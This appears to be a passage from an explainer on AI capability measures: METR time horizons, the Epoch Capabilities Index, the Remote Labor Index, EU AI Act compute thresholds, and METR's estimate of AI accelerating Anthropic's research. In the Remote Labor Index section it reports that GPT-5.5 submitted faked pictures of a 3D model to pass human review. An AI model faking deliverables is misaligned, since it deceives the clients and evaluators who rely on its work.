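Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the task length, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of two hours and a *k* of 1, the chance of success is 80% for a 30-minute task, 50% for a two-hour task and 20% for an eight-hour task. The 80% time horizon, which METR also publishes, would then be 30 minutes, a quarter of the 50% horizon.

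A model with a two-hour time horizon should succeed on about half of two-hour tasks, but its chance on any particular task can be far from even. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is based on how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

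Hours of human work are easy to understand and have no upper limit, but METR can run out of long tasks. It can then tell that a model's horizon is long, but not whether it is 20 hours or 200. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the best-known chart in AI might soon be obsolete. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

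The tasks are also a narrow sample of work. METR's contractors start with little knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new freelancer two hours. An employee who knows the code might need much less time. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. METR expects time horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

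### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models on one scale even if they took different tests. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines 41 benchmarks. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners sometimes have to compare students who took different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

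*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how sharply it separates models whose capability is close to its difficulty. A model is expected to score 50% when *C* equals *D*. Epoch AI estimates all three values jointly from the models' scores, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. The index uses no information about size or compute, so researchers can test whether either predicts it without circular reasoning.

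The table shows expected scores on two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. The lower two rows extend Epoch AI's example with the same formula.

| Model's ECI | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 170 | 88% | 99% |
| 180 | 94% | 99.9% |

Going from 140 to 150 on Epoch AI's index raises the ARC-AGI score by 47 percentage points, but going from 170 to 180 raises it by less than one. Once every strong model gets nearly everything right on a benchmark, it can't show which model is better. Epoch AI can add harder benchmarks to the index, as long as enough models take both the old tests and the new ones to link them.

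The formula also partly answers Lewis. Wherever a model starts, ten extra points multiply its odds of success by about 2.2 on WeirdML and about 8 on ARC-AGI. A point therefore has a fixed meaning, but only because Epoch AI assumed this shape for the curve.

A single number can also hide large differences between abilities. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) splits the index into fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering tests. In the summer of 2026, models had passed every human group on scientific knowledge and were just reaching skilled generalists on agentic work, while human experts still led on fluid intelligence. Four of the ten runs of the analysis placed the human groups somewhat differently, which moved the dates when models reached them by months or years.

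Contamination and tuning to the tests can also inflate an index. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, add that benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade, and that designers often set the difficulty to suit earlier AI models instead of human workers. They gave models work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded it by the standards they apply to people. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models, including the two with the highest ECI, met the standard for an employee. So ranking first on the index doesn't mean that a model can do a particular job.

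### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on complete freelance projects. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected 240 projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork. The projects cover 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis, and the median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version. The score is the share of projects that pass.

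The best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026 and 41.3% in November 2026. Anthropic published the latest score, achieved by Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, along with scores of about 21% each for its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. With 240 projects, chance would usually move a score of 41% by no more than about six points either way, so it can't explain a rise this large.

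Better models explain only part of the rise. In the July tests, a second agent reviewed each piece of work as a demanding client would and sent it back for corrections until it accepted the work or the budget ran out. The budget was $150 per project for Claude Fable 5, whose tokens cost more, and $50 for the other models. Fable 5's lead over GPT-5.5, which scored 6.3%, therefore partly reflects its larger budget. An employer may want to know what the whole system can do at any price, but a forecaster tracking how fast models improve should compare them with the same tools and at several fixed budgets.

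The resources a model uses at run time matter just as much for benchmark indices. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis with a score of 65. But O'Shei (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* that the model took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task, and wrote almost four times as many tokens as the median model.

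The Remote Labor Index is expensive to run because AI models can't yet replace its human judges. When the Center for AI Safety tried AI judges, they scored GPT-5.5 nearly three times as high as the human judges did, and Opus 4.8 about 2.5 times as high, although they ranked the models in roughly the right order. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted faked pictures of a 3D model, and a judge could discover this only by opening the 3D model.

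新智元 reports that longer tasks are harder for AI in programming, but that this pattern doesn't hold for the projects in the index. A forecaster therefore can't use a time horizon measured on software to assume that a model can do design work of the same length.

### Size thresholds in law

Lawmakers use size to decide which models need extra oversight. Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks and can argue that the model is an exception. Unless that argument succeeds, the developer must test the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

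Parameter counts have a smaller role. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, using criteria set out in Annex XIII. These include the number of parameters, which is listed first, as well as training data, compute, benchmark results and the number of users. Recital 98 suggests treating a model as general-purpose if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data. Recitals help courts interpret the law but create no duties.

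In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission instead based its test for a general-purpose model on training compute. Its indicative threshold is 10²³ FLOP, and the model must also be able to generate language, images or video. This test can give a very different result from the billion-parameter figure. At 20 training tokens per parameter, a model with a billion parameters takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP to train, less than an eight-hundredth of the Commission's threshold. The model would need about 17 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold.

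The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission can enforce them with fines from August 2026. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, has a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

Timing is the best argument for a compute threshold. Developers reserve chips and plan training runs well in advance, so they can know before training ends whether a model will pass the threshold, as recital 112 of the EU AI Act points out. Evaluators can't run benchmarks on a model until it exists. If regulators waited for the results, a company might already be using a dangerous model internally by the time regulators learned of it.

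However, training compute doesn't capture what a model gains from computing at run time. The Act counts computing used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data, but the total stays the same if users later let the model reason ten times as long. That omission has become more serious. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) links a recent speed-up in several measures to reasoning models, which arrived as developers increased both run-time computing and reinforcement learning.

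A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as algorithms improve. If efficiency triples each year, as Epoch AI has estimated, an ability that took 10²⁵ FLOP when the Act entered into force in August 2024 would take only about 1.1 × 10²⁴ two years later. A model with that ability would then escape the presumption. The Commission can change the threshold or designate such a model individually, but to designate it, the Commission has to find out what the model can do. Compute therefore works best as a filter that regulators use to choose which models to test first.

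### Two models compared

These indicators can lead to different decisions, as with DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B, two base models in the Qwen team's comparison. The table lists their scores alongside the developers' figures for size and training data.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-32B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 32 billion |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 32 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 36 trillion |
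| Training compute (6 × active parameters × tokens) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Memory for the weights at 8 bits | 671 GB | 32 GB |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 87.2 | 83.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder questions) | 59.8 | 65.5 |
| EvalPlus (programming) | 63.8 | 72.1 |

DeepSeek-V3 has 21 times as many total parameters as Qwen3-32B and slightly more active parameters. But Qwen3-32B used more training compute, because it was trained on more than twice as much text. It also does better on the harder questions and on programming. DeepSeek-V3 does better on broad knowledge, as one would expect if total parameters mainly help a model store facts, but it leads by only 3.6 points.

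The ECI formula can combine the three tests. It can be rearranged to give the capability gap between two models as the difference between their log-odds of success on a test, divided by that test's slope. If each test had a slope of 0.1, Qwen3-32B would lead by 2.4 points on MMLU-Pro and 3.8 on EvalPlus, and DeepSeek-V3 would lead by 2.9 on MMLU. A simple average would put Qwen3-32B ahead by 1.1 points, which is nearly a tie on a scale where GPT-5 is 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Adding two more tests like MMLU would put DeepSeek-V3 ahead.

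Someone choosing a base model for programming should therefore use the programming score and pick Qwen3-32B. The counts are more useful for estimating costs. Qwen3-32B needs about a twentieth of the memory but does 86% as much arithmetic per token, so it reduces computation only slightly unless its answers are also shorter. A regulator using the EU's compute threshold would presume that neither model poses a systemic risk.

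Training compute predicted the programming result here, but it would have wrongly ranked Qwen2.5-72B above Qwen3-32B. By the same formula, Qwen2.5-72B took more compute to train, about 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but it did worse on most of the Qwen team's tests.

### Dating future abilities

A forecaster can predict when AI will be able to do something by extending the trend in a direct measure. Suppose the best model has a time horizon of 16 hours. Reaching 160 hours, or about a month of full-time work, would require 3.3 doublings. That would take 23 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, or 13 months if it doubles every four. The growth rate matters more than a modest error in the starting point, as it did in the forecasts based on the brain.

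Epoch AI fitted eight growth curves to older data and checked how well each predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three of four measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests). The best fit used separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. But several other curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine the exact growth rate.

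The remaining measure, based on WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML problem and can't use outside tools. Developers have also not focused on this kind of work. Epoch AI warns that the speed-up may be limited to areas such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. A forecaster should therefore choose a measure close to the ability being forecast and give the dates predicted by several plausible curves.

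Compute is still useful for judging how long a trend can last. Companies plan data centres years in advance, and money, electricity and chips limit how much they can build. A curve fitted to test scores contains none of this information. Forecasts of effective compute can include it, if forecasters keep updating their estimate of how fast algorithms improve.

### Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

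Forecasters increasingly want to know how much AI is helping to build its successors. Any resulting speed-up might not show up in any count, so METR used a capability index to look for a speed-up at Anthropic. METR staff worked there for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR warned that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated and that their link to messier real-world work is uncertain.

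Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR could confidently rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration in Anthropic's AI R&D. Someone who tracked only training compute would therefore have missed the acceleration. METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of it, but outsiders can't check this. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its researchers found most informative.

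The acceleration may have other explanations. The critic Nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and that Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may have gained later from the same change in training. This fits METR's finding that factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, though METR thinks AI explains most of it now.

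Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share falls below 50% once one allows for the computing used in experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used to train models, which is a different quantity. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

To triple the rate of progress with labour alone, AI would have to make researchers about 7.4 times as productive, or 4.2 times if research compute also doubled. Tadepalli reasons that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more compute. Even if AI is then still the indirect cause of the faster progress, the distinction matters to a regulator because it is easier to limit research compute than to limit how much researchers use AI.

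Measures of how much faster individual researchers work can't settle the question either. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling the overall rate of progress requires a much larger speed-up in research labour. If compute and algorithms contribute equally and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate. Labour is only one input to better algorithms, and new ideas get harder to find, so Cotra thinks AI may need to make researchers about ten times as productive. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12. But in a May review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) judged that a staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small and it is hard to get accurate answers to such questions.

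These measurements now have practical consequences. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for accelerated progress, which is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the reason. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold by mid-July. On 10 November Anthropic said it had met the threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. To judge such decisions, outside evaluators need regular access to figures on a company's training compute, research compute and staff numbers, and to its models' scores on tasks that are still hard enough to show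 a difference.
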